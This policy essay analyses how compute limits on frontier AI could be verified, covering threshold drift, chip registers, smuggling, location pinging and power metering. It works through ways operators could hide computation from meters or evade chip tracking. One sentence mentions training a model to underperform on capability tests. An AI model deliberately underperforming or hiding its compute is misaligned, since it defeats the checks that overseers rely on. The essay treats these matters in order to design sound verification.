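A significant quantity of plutonium is an amount, and how long a state takes to make a bomb from it is a separate question. With compute, amount and time are linked, because a violator can use fewer chips for longer. Inspectors who could rule out a hidden cluster of more than 10,000 chips would have at least seven months to find a smaller one before it completed a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If they could rule out only clusters of more than 100,000 chips, they would have about three weeks. A compute threshold therefore needs both a limit on hidden chips and a deadline for finding them.

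The unit is also less uniform than a kilogram. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations can take half the time if the developer uses the less precise format. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies record chip-hours and convert them to "H100-equivalents", weighting each type of chip by its quality. This avoids counting operations, but the parties would have to agree on the weights and add new ones for each generation of chips.

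A single run can also be a small share of a developer's total compute. At $2 per chip-hour, the price Baker and colleagues assume for an H100, the 69 million chip-hours in a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost about $140 million. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The run would be about 1.4 per cent of that. If inspectors measured the company's quarterly compute with an error of 1 per cent, as in the example of the reprocessing plant, the smallest discrepancy they could reliably detect would be more than two such runs. Their error may well be smaller, since chips can be counted. But a fixed threshold becomes harder to police as a developer's total compute grows, just as 8 kg of missing plutonium is harder to detect at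 a larger plant.

### Why the threshold drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how quickly this happens. They first used the results of 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's score depends on its training compute and the quality of its algorithms:

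capability = *k* × ln(training operations) + *b*

Here *k* describes how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and *b* describes the quality of the algorithms. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The natural logarithm of the training compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77, each year, so the compute itself falls by a factor of e<sup>1.77</sup>, or about six.

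At that rate, a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations soon becomes outdated. The table shows what a developer would need in later years to match a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations at the start.

| Years later | Operations needed | Chips for a 29-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 100,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 16,700 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2,800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 460 |

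Baker and colleagues designed their verification methods for jobs that use thousands of chips for several months. Within two years, the run in the table would be too small for these methods.

The factor of six is very uncertain. Estimates from the three Llama families range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, mostly because the families give different values of *k*. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

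The rate may also depend on the size of the run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> operations, with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold over the period and better model designs 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, suggests that the difference may arise because many new methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones. This would make an inspector's job somewhat easier, because a violator with a small hidden cluster would not get the full benefit of methods developed for large ones. It would help less with the first step in the table, from 10<sup>26</sup>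 to about 10<sup>25</sup>, because both runs are large.

There is now direct evidence that the old American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is too high to catch many of the best models. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. As Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Some of these models set new performance records.

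The next day, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong called this "really bad news" for agreements based on compute. The post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), also reported a clarification on social media that the figure included the later stages of training. The contributor had in mind a proposal to publish advances in algorithms, which assumes that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If the best models need less compute than the proposal's designers thought, some unwatched clusters may already be large enough.

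Vladimir Nesov, another contributor, replied that the answer depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. Kaplan had written only about most models, and Nesov guessed that Anthropic's strongest series, Claude Fable, was an exception. If the first Fable 5 model took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the methods discovered since are three times as efficient, a rival would still need 10<sup>26</sup> to match it. Those figures are guesses, but the reasoning is sound. Kaplan's disclosure shows that 10<sup>26</sup> is the wrong threshold for many models, but a different threshold might still work.

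### Compute outside the main training run

A threshold also depends on which stages of training count towards it. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then has it attempt tasks and adjusts it according to how well it does. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted text about equally well after pretraining. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gap came from reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had almost the same pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140. Radar Digital cautions that the tests behind such scores were not all set up in the same way.

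An inspector who counted only pretraining compute would miss the gains from reinforcement learning. The fix is fairly simple in principle, since reinforcement learning runs on the same chips and the rules can include it in the total.

Compute used to run a finished model is harder to include. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI agents solve harder tasks when evaluators let them use more compute before stopping. A model below the training threshold might therefore do dangerous things if its owner runs it on enough chips. A limit on training alone would not cover this use, but an account of all the chip-hours in a data centre would at least record it.

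Learning from other models is a bigger problem for the accounts. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, so much of the compute behind the new model's abilities is recorded in someone else's accounts. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate for this reason. The AI Futures Project describes a deliberate version, in which a company has an outside firm generate and grade training data and then buys the results. The project would ban buying AI-generated data and training on customers' conversations. Larsen and Dean would instead let companies learn from answers they have given to customers, but would report the compute behind those answers separately. Both proposals require inspectors to trace where training data came from, which chip meters do not record.

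Some dangerous systems may need little compute. *Beyond Compute*, a 2025 conference paper, notes that biological design tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, use far less than advanced language models. It adds that a system specialised in cyberattacks would not need broad reasoning. For such systems the first premise of the argument fails, and an agreement covering them would need other methods. The premise is much stronger for frontier general-purpose models, which have so far needed very large clusters.

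### Limits that allow for drift

The parties could respond to drift by updating the threshold. The Institute for Law & AI, in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, recommends treating a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a procedure for updating it. The parties could lower it on a fixed schedule, but they would have to choose a rate, and the estimates run from one to fifty. The AI Futures Project proposes that governments test models regularly and adjust its compute limits in response. This seems better, but the accounts would then depend on tests that a developer might try to manipulate, for instance by training a model to underperform.

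A lower threshold also covers more developers. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the end of 2028. Lowering an international limit from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> could therefore require inspecting much of the industry rather than a few companies.

Larsen and Dean propose a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable, including experiments, data generation and training, instead of a threshold for individual runs. Companies would regularly report how they divide their compute among uses in a verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), which an outside auditor would check. A developer would gain nothing by splitting a large run into small ones, but the auditor would have to decide which work counts as capabilities research.

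Such a cap also slows the search for better algorithms, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress as proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>. In an example by Larsen and Dean, a company devotes 64 per cent of its compute to capabilities research. In Tadepalli's model, cutting that to 15 per cent, the cap Larsen and Dean examine, would roughly halve the rate of progress if labour stayed the same. The reduction would be larger if AI systems did much of the labour, since they run on the same chips. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They consider that too short and would use the time to prepare a more durable agreement.

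Anthropic's position supports this approach more than its disclosure about 10<sup>26</sup> might suggest. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) describes compute as powering the development of more capable models, and includes compute allocation among the three things the company proposes to measure for the public, although Kaplan argues that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. Anthropic can have small training runs and still spend enormous sums because the money also pays for experiments and for serving customers.

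Caps on research compute have their own weakness. Because the chips are durable and stay in place, a company that left the agreement could return them to research at once. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call this a compute overhang. They point out that limiting the models themselves creates a different overhang, because researchers keep discovering better algorithms that others can steal or that the company can use when the limit ends.

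A percentage cap also loosens as a company's compute grows. You found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year. If its stock of chips grew at the same rate, 15 per cent of next year's compute would equal 60 per cent of this year's. A cap in H100-equivalent hours would not grow with the company, but the parties would still have to lower it as researchers learned to do more with each hour.

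## Counting chips from factory to data centre

Any cap on computing time depends on an accurate count of chips. If a company declares 100,000 chips but owns 120,000, an inspector can meter every declared chip and still miss a sixth of the company's capacity. Chips are easier to count than plutonium in solution, but they change owners many times after leaving the factory, and smugglers have taken hundreds of thousands of them to China in violation of US export law.

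### From wafer to rack

An AI chip begins on a wafer, a disc of silicon about 30 cm across. A designer such as Nvidia sends its design to a chip factory, which prints it many times on each wafer. Each copy is called a die, and a wafer fits about 60 dies the size of an H100's. A packaging plant mounts each working die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it working. Server makers then build the finished chips into computers, often eight to a machine, and sell them to data centres directly or through dealers.

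| Step | Who does it | What they could report |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | TSMC for most AI chips, and a few rivals | Wafers processed, working dies, scrap |
| Memory | Mainly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Stacks shipped to each packaging plant |
| Packaging | TSMC and a few specialists | Finished chips, each with a serial number |
| Server assembly | Many firms, including Supermicro, Dell and Asus | Which chips are in which server |
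| Sale | Many distributors and resellers | Buyer and destination |
| Installation | Cloud companies and other owners | Building, rack and network connections |

The first three steps are the easiest place to start counting. Most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan, whose disputed status complicates any treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. A similar arrangement could cover chips.

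A factory could still hide chips by exaggerating its scrap. Suppose it processes 10,000 wafers with 60 dies each and reports that 70 per cent of the dies work, which makes 420,000 chips. If 75 per cent really work, it has 30,000 unreported chips. Inspectors could check the factory's figures against the memory makers' records. An H100 needs five working stacks of memory, so someone would have to obtain 150,000 extra stacks without the memory makers reporting them. Inspectors could also watch the factory destroy its failed dies. Scher and colleagues propose a similar rule for finished chips, under which a broken chip counts as working until inspectors have certified its destruction.

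American export rules already make these steps a checkpoint. If a chip's designer lacks American approval, the factory and the packaging plant must presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, and so fall under export controls, unless they can show otherwise. A November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, left them fewer ways to do so, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

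Chips become harder to follow after packaging. The researcher Jacob Feldgoise explained in an interview with Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that designers often do not sell to the final user. A chip may first pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale is an opportunity for smuggling.

### Two entries for every transfer

A chip register would track each chip through these sales. The packaging plant would open an entry with the chip's type and serial number. Whenever the chip changed hands, the sender would record the shipment and the receiver would separately record the arrival. Inspectors would investigate if the two records disagreed or the receiver never recorded an arrival.

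Nuclear accounting has the same check. It compares the amount a sender declares for a batch with the amount the receiver measures, and the gap is called the "shipper/receiver difference". A small difference is normal for plutonium, but chip counts should match exactly. If a distributor ships 800 chips and the buyer reports 792, one eight-chip server is missing, and the register shows which one.

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap does not prove smuggling, because customs statistics can disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods travelling through a third country. A register of serial numbers would give investigators a list of particular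 servers to look for.

Double entry does not catch diversion if the buyer is a front. American prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed most of them on to China. Both companies would have recorded those sales correctly. But the indictment, as quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), alleges that the buyer had nowhere to store or use so many servers, which a visit would have revealed.

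Someone did make such visits in the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but when Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment it found the equivalent of about 86,000. This amounts to a nuclear-style balance for a single company:

136,000 received − 86,000 found = 50,000 unaccounted for

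More than a third of the chips were missing. They may not all have gone to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

More than a year later, nobody had published a full account. In December 2026, senators repeatedly asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and he gave no number. McGuire, in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, notes that Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers. McGuire wants investigators to use the records of Nvidia and all its customers to establish which data centres received the chips, which would in effect mean building a register after the event.

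### How many chips have gone astray

Megaspeed is one of many cases. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. The routes include purchases by universities and shipment through Southeast Asia.

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

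Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. It first added up publicly alleged diversions, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for doubtful allegations and undetected cases. It assumed that investigators had detected between 10 and 80 per cent of the trade, with 25 per cent as the middle value. This gave 530,000. It then estimated sales inside China by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell, which gave 700,000. The agreement is reassuring, but both estimates rely heavily on guesses about unobserved trade.

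Other estimates overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together.

These numbers describe a trade that has no chip register, so they are a poor guide to how many chips would go untracked if there were one. They do show how little outsiders can establish without a register. Epoch AI's range spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 13 clusters of 100,000, each able to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about a month.

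### A hardware inventory report

A register of transfers also needs to be checked against a periodic count. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) models this count on nuclear practice. She reviewed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to judge whether a state is keeping its promises and looked for an AI equivalent of each. She rated the equivalents on how hard they would be to build, whether they needed several states to cooperate, who would want them and how soon they could start.

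One of the tools is the physical inventory listing, the itemised list that a nuclear plant's operator draws up at each stocktake. Krawec's equivalent is a "hardware inventory report" for each data centre, in which the developer or the data centre's operator would list the AI chips, ordinary processors, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems. The other equipment would help an inspector check the declared number of AI chips. For example, cooling for 20,000 chips in a hall with 10,000 declared would need explaining. The report would go confidentially to a verification body, as states' declarations go to the IAEA.

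Krawec considers the idea sound but rates its feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand such reports. She rates a public database of news, patents, company announcements and shipping records as highly feasible, since researchers could build one without anyone's permission. Voluntary disclosure by developers falls in between.

Her rating reflects politics more than engineering, and a single government could do part of the work alone. The American rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. According to Morrison Foerster, it exempts sales to qualifying American-owned buyers there if the exporter reports them. Such reports could feed a national register. But China and the United States would each have little reason to trust a register that only the other could check.

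### Sixteen chips as the limit

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute try to supply the missing authority in their draft agreement of November 2025. The institute argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would probably cause human extinction. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence for as long as necessary, possibly decades, under a council whose first members would be the United States and China.

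The draft sets three thresholds for training.

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10<sup>22</sup> | The developer must report the run beforehand and obtain inspectors' approval |
| More than 10<sup>23</sup> | Prohibited for further training of an existing model |
| More than 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited for any training run |

The highest threshold is a hundredth of the 10<sup>26</sup> in the abandoned American rule. Scher and colleagues set it slightly below the compute used to train strong models in 2025, so that better algorithms would not immediately make permitted training runs dangerous.

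The proposal would enforce the thresholds by controlling where chips can be. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place, or linked by a fast network, would have to keep them in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. A cheat with a single unmonitored group of 16 H100s, running at 40 per cent utilisation, would need about 18 days to reach the reporting threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> operations and about five years to reach the highest threshold of 10<sup>24</sup>.

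States would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to move their larger clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections to one another. They would update the register at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move. If there were too many facilities to monitor, the coalition's technical body could tell a state to merge some.

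Gathering the chips in a limited number of buildings makes the accounts much simpler, since inspectors don't have to track every buyer in the world. It also gives each state's rivals a list of targets. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, because other states could more easily disable the chips of a government that broke the agreement, though that government's generals would probably disagree. There is some precedent for accepting this risk, since the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons under the START I treaty of 1991.

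The 16-chip limit would also become less strict as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so the limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year and two chips after two years to stay equally strict. Under Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate, it would have to drop below three chips in the first year. The draft therefore also bans much research on algorithms, but inspectors cannot verify compliance with that ban by counting chips.

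### Checking 300 chips in 100,000

Inspectors can check a register by sampling it at random, without examining every chip. Suppose an operator declares 100,000 chips and 1 per cent of them are missing. An inspector picks 300 serial numbers at random, goes to the listed racks and checks that the right chips are there. Each check has a 99 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong, so the chance that all 300 find nothing wrong is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 per cent. This leaves about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip.

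For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the number of checks is roughly three times the declared stock divided by the number missing.

| Declared chips | Missing chips | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 2,950 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 30,000 |

As at the reprocessing plant, a fixed loss becomes harder to find as the total grows, but chip inspectors can always detect a smaller loss by checking more chips.

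Inspectors have to spread their checks across many servers. A hurried inspector might open 38 eight-chip servers and record about 300 chips. If the operator has removed whole servers, those 300 chips count as only 38 checks, and the chance of detecting the missing chips drops from 95 to about 32 per cent. The operator must also be unable to predict which chips will be checked or to put a false label on a cheap chip. False labels are less of a worry if each chip holds a secret key that can prove its identity electronically.

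This procedure finds registered chips that are missing from the building. To find unregistered chips there, the inspector has to choose racks at random and look up their chips in the register. Neither method helps with undeclared buildings.

### Timing a chip's reply

Visits are expensive, so several researchers have proposed checking locations remotely. The leading method is "ping-based" verification. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a signal, and the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity. Because nothing travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

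maximum distance = speed of light × delay / 2

A reply within 4 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 600 km away. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there could not reply to a Singapore landmark in less than 17 milliseconds. Signals travel more slowly in cables than light does in a vacuum, and they rarely take the shortest route, so a chip may seem farther away than it is, but it cannot seem nearer unless someone has copied its secret key to another device.

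Satellite positioning would be simpler, but the signals are too weak to penetrate a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Ping-based checks need little new equipment. Nvidia could add the function to existing chips with a software update, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, which cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide.

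The most thorough assessment so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise and two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in September 2026. They compared physical visits, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only ping-based checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. They also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them.

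CSET expects a ping-based system to have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". An earlier study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), *Location Verification for AI Chips*, gave a more optimistic estimate of under $1 million to set up a system and run it for several years. CSET concludes that the system would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that its serious shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends letting companies try different methods before the government mandates one, and using physical inspections to follow up leads.

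A chip that is switched off cannot reply, and Scher and colleagues point out that owners could refuse the software update. Under export controls, a chip that does not reply may be in China or just in storage. An international agreement could be stricter and require the owner of any declared chip that did not reply to produce it for inspection.

The method is also better at checking which country a chip is in than which building. A limit of 600 km can show that a chip is not in Hong Kong, but it cannot distinguish a declared data centre from an undeclared one in the next town. American and Chinese inspectors verifying a treaty would mostly be checking chips that were legally in each other's countries, so they would need closer landmarks or frequent visits.

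Knowing a chip's location is also of little use unless someone knows where the chip should be. CSET recommends making one organisation responsible for recording each chip's intended location through every change of owner, and IAPS suggests combining location checks with a central registry. Both proposals need something very like the register of transfers.

### Chips sold before the register opened

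Any register will start late, because companies had already sold more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That total comes partly from financial reports and analysts' estimates, so even the size of the opening inventory is uncertain. If inspectors failed to find 2 per cent of it, 300,000 H100-equivalents would be missing from the accounts.

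One way to deal with chips older than the register is to wait, because newer chips soon provide most of the computing power. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the total stock of computing power had grown 2.6-fold in a year, so chips that existed at the start of that year made up 38 per cent of the stock at its end. If growth continued at that rate, chips older than the register would hold 15 per cent of the total computing power after two years and 6 per cent after three.

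Scher and colleagues reject this argument for waiting because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They are right for any agreement with a fixed threshold. After three years, the missing 300,000 H100-equivalents would be a tiny part of the world's compute, but those still working could do as much as before. The argument is stronger if the agreement caps each country's share of world compute, or if the parties mainly fear a rival who needs the largest clusters.

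Voluntary declarations would not be enough. According to Scher and colleagues, China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. The designers' sales records would be a better starting point. Inspectors could match the serial numbers sold against those that owners declared, then ask the last known buyer about each undeclared chip. Tracing a chip would be easy if a cloud company had bought it directly from Nvidia, but much harder if it had passed through several resellers.

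The work is somewhat easier because most AI compute has gone to two countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 per cent. The two governments could therefore account for most of the opening inventory under their own laws, although each would still have to convince the other that its list was complete.

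### A chip in Malaysia and a user in China

Even a perfect register of locations would not show who was using the chips. In March 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia carrying hard drives full of data. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models home. The chips would have stayed in Malaysia, so a check of serial numbers would have found every chip where it was registered.

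Customers can also rent chips over the internet, without travelling. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Epoch AI leaves such rentals out of its smuggling estimate because American rules generally allowed them at the time.

The American government tightened those rules on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on physical exports. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. The rule applies wherever the data centre is and covers later changes of use as well as the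 original sale.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits it handles in each calculation. An H100 scores 15,824, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centres count together, so a provider cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work over several sites.

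A customer just below the threshold could still complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow anyone. With 758 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, this would take about 39 days. The customer could also divide its work among unconnected providers, each of which would see only its own part.

To apply such a rule, an inspector needs to know which company rented each group of chips, who owns that company and how much computing power it received. A register of transfers includes none of this information. A chip may change owners only a few times, but a cloud provider can rent it to a different customer every hour, and the only complete record of those rentals is at the data centre.

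## Metering use at the data centre

A provider keeps its own rental records, so an inspector needs independent instruments to check them. Nuclear inspectors put theirs at the strategic points where material enters and leaves a process. At a data centre, the nearest equivalents are the places that electricity and data pass through.

| Place | What a meter records | What an inspector can infer | What stays hidden |
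|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | The whole site's electricity | Roughly how many chips are running and, with a fast meter, the rhythm of a large training run | Which chips are busy, and with what |
| Power unit of a rack or server | Electricity for a group of chips | Chip-hours in use | The number of operations |
| Supply line of one chip | Current, up to millions of times a second | The type of work | The model, the data and the purpose |
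| Links between chips or servers | Data exchanged | Whether the chips are working on one job | Work that stays inside one chip or server |
| Links to the outside | Requests, replies and files | Whether large results are leaving | Work whose results stay inside |

Meters closer to the chips give more information, but a site needs many more of them. Baker and colleagues expect a few standard electricity meters to be enough for a whole site. Measuring each chip precisely might require server makers to fit a sensor between every chip and its power supply. A compromise is to meter the unit that distributes power to each server and use the readings to count chip-hours. This should be fairly easy, because a busy chip draws far more power than an idle one. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor to the H100, can draw about 400 watts at full load. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker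 and Graham, 2026) reports measurements of 63 to 96 watts when it was idle.

Inspectors can also check meters at two levels against each other. Suppose the grid meter shows an average of 100 megawatts, the rack meters add up to 78, and cooling and other equipment account for 20. The other 2 megawatts may be lost in transformers and cables or be powering more than a thousand chips in an undeclared room. Energy is conserved, so this is a proper material balance, though a 1 per cent error at the grid meter amounts to 1 megawatt.

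### From electricity to operations

If an agreement limits chip-hours, the rack meters may be enough. If it limits operations, inspectors have to convert electricity into arithmetic, for which Baker and colleagues give this formula:

total operations = ∫ *P*(*t*) × *E*(*M*(*t*)) d*t*

*P*(*t*) is the power the chips draw at time *t*, in watts (joules per second). *E* is their efficiency, in operations per joule. *M*(*t*) stands for the measured conditions that affect efficiency, such as temperature, cooling and wear. The integral adds up the operations over the accounting period. Baker and colleagues state the efficiency in operations per watt, but the units cancel only if it is per joule.

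A chip that draws a steady 400 watts for an hour uses 1.44 million joules. At half a trillion operations per joule, that comes to 7.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. An inspector cannot look up the number of operations per joule in a table.

Running time and power readings are imprecise measures of a chip's work, partly because utilisation varies. Baker and colleagues put it anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. Two chips could therefore run for the same hour and differ almost a hundredfold in the work they do. Their power readings would differ much less, because a chip that is waiting for data still uses electricity.

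The energy per operation also varies. A chip does arithmetic by switching transistors, and the energy this takes depends on how many switch and on the square of the voltage. Kimpson and colleagues ran matrix multiplications, the main calculation in AI, on an A100 in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory use. The energy per operation ranged from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on 8-bit numbers to 19.5 on 32-bit numbers. Changing the format alone changed the energy by a factor of 13.5, and changing the numbers being multiplied changed it by a factor of nearly two.

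Clock speed matters because a chip needs a higher voltage to run faster. Kimpson and colleagues could not control the clock on their machine, but they estimate from the physics that voltage could add another factor of about 1.5. Temperature usually has a smaller effect. A hot chip wastes more current and may slow down to prevent damage. Baker and colleagues cite a report from Meta that the speed of its Llama 3 training run varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day.

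On the A100, one kilowatt-hour can power from 1.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 4.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. An inspector who can confirm that a job used 16-bit numbers narrows that range to a factor of two.

### What a power meter can miss

Even a factor of two leaves a lot of room for hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work an inspector with a perfect power meter could be unable to rule out, if the inspector already knew that the declared job had run in its declared format. They expressed this as a share of the most work the chip could do in that time.

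Suppose a declared 16-bit job takes up 42 per cent of an A100's capacity. An honest job might use as much as 2.19 picojoules per operation, so the inspector has to accept that much. If the job really used only 1.10, the operator has 1.09 picojoules to spare for each declared operation, and a hidden operation can cost as little as 0.51. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power adds hidden work worth another 0.26 of capacity:

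0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16

The hidden work also has to fit into the remaining 58 per cent of the time. The chip does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the limit here is 2 × 0.58, which is also 1.16. In the worst case, the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's declared capacity.

A real operator could probably hide less computation, because the calculation makes every assumption in the cheat's favour and its lowest-energy operations multiply zeros, which does no useful work. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, one honest and one with extra work hidden in it. The hidden work reached 41% of the chip's capacity. If that share held across 100,000 H100s, the hidden work would total 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about four weeks.

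If inspectors rerun the declared job on their own chips and measure its energy use, the worst case for hidden work falls from 1.16 to 0.34. It falls to 0.059 if they can also assume that the hidden work resembles real AI calculations and that the chip was warm throughout. At 0.059, 100,000 H100s would need more than six months to hide 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But rerunning the job helps only if the inspectors know the clock speed the operator used, and nobody yet has a deployable way of reading it independently. If they don't know the clock speed, the worst case stays close to 1.

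These figures come from A100s tested one at a time, while a facility has thousands of chips that share power and cooling. They are still a strong reason not to rely on an electricity bill to enforce a limit on computing operations.

### The rhythm of a training run

A power meter may be better at showing what kind of work the chips are doing than how much. When thousands of chips train one model, they all calculate, then exchange results before starting the next step. Their power use falls during the exchange, and the cycle repeats about once a second. A meter on the grid connection of a large site would show this as a regular rise and fall in power.

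*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector for this pulse. The detector divides the readings into 16-second frames, finds the frequencies that stand out in each one, and searches for a path through them that shifts only gradually. A detector tuned to a fixed frequency would soon lose the signal, because the pace of a real training run varies as chips overheat or network links become congested. Astronomers use the same technique to search for faint gravitational waves.

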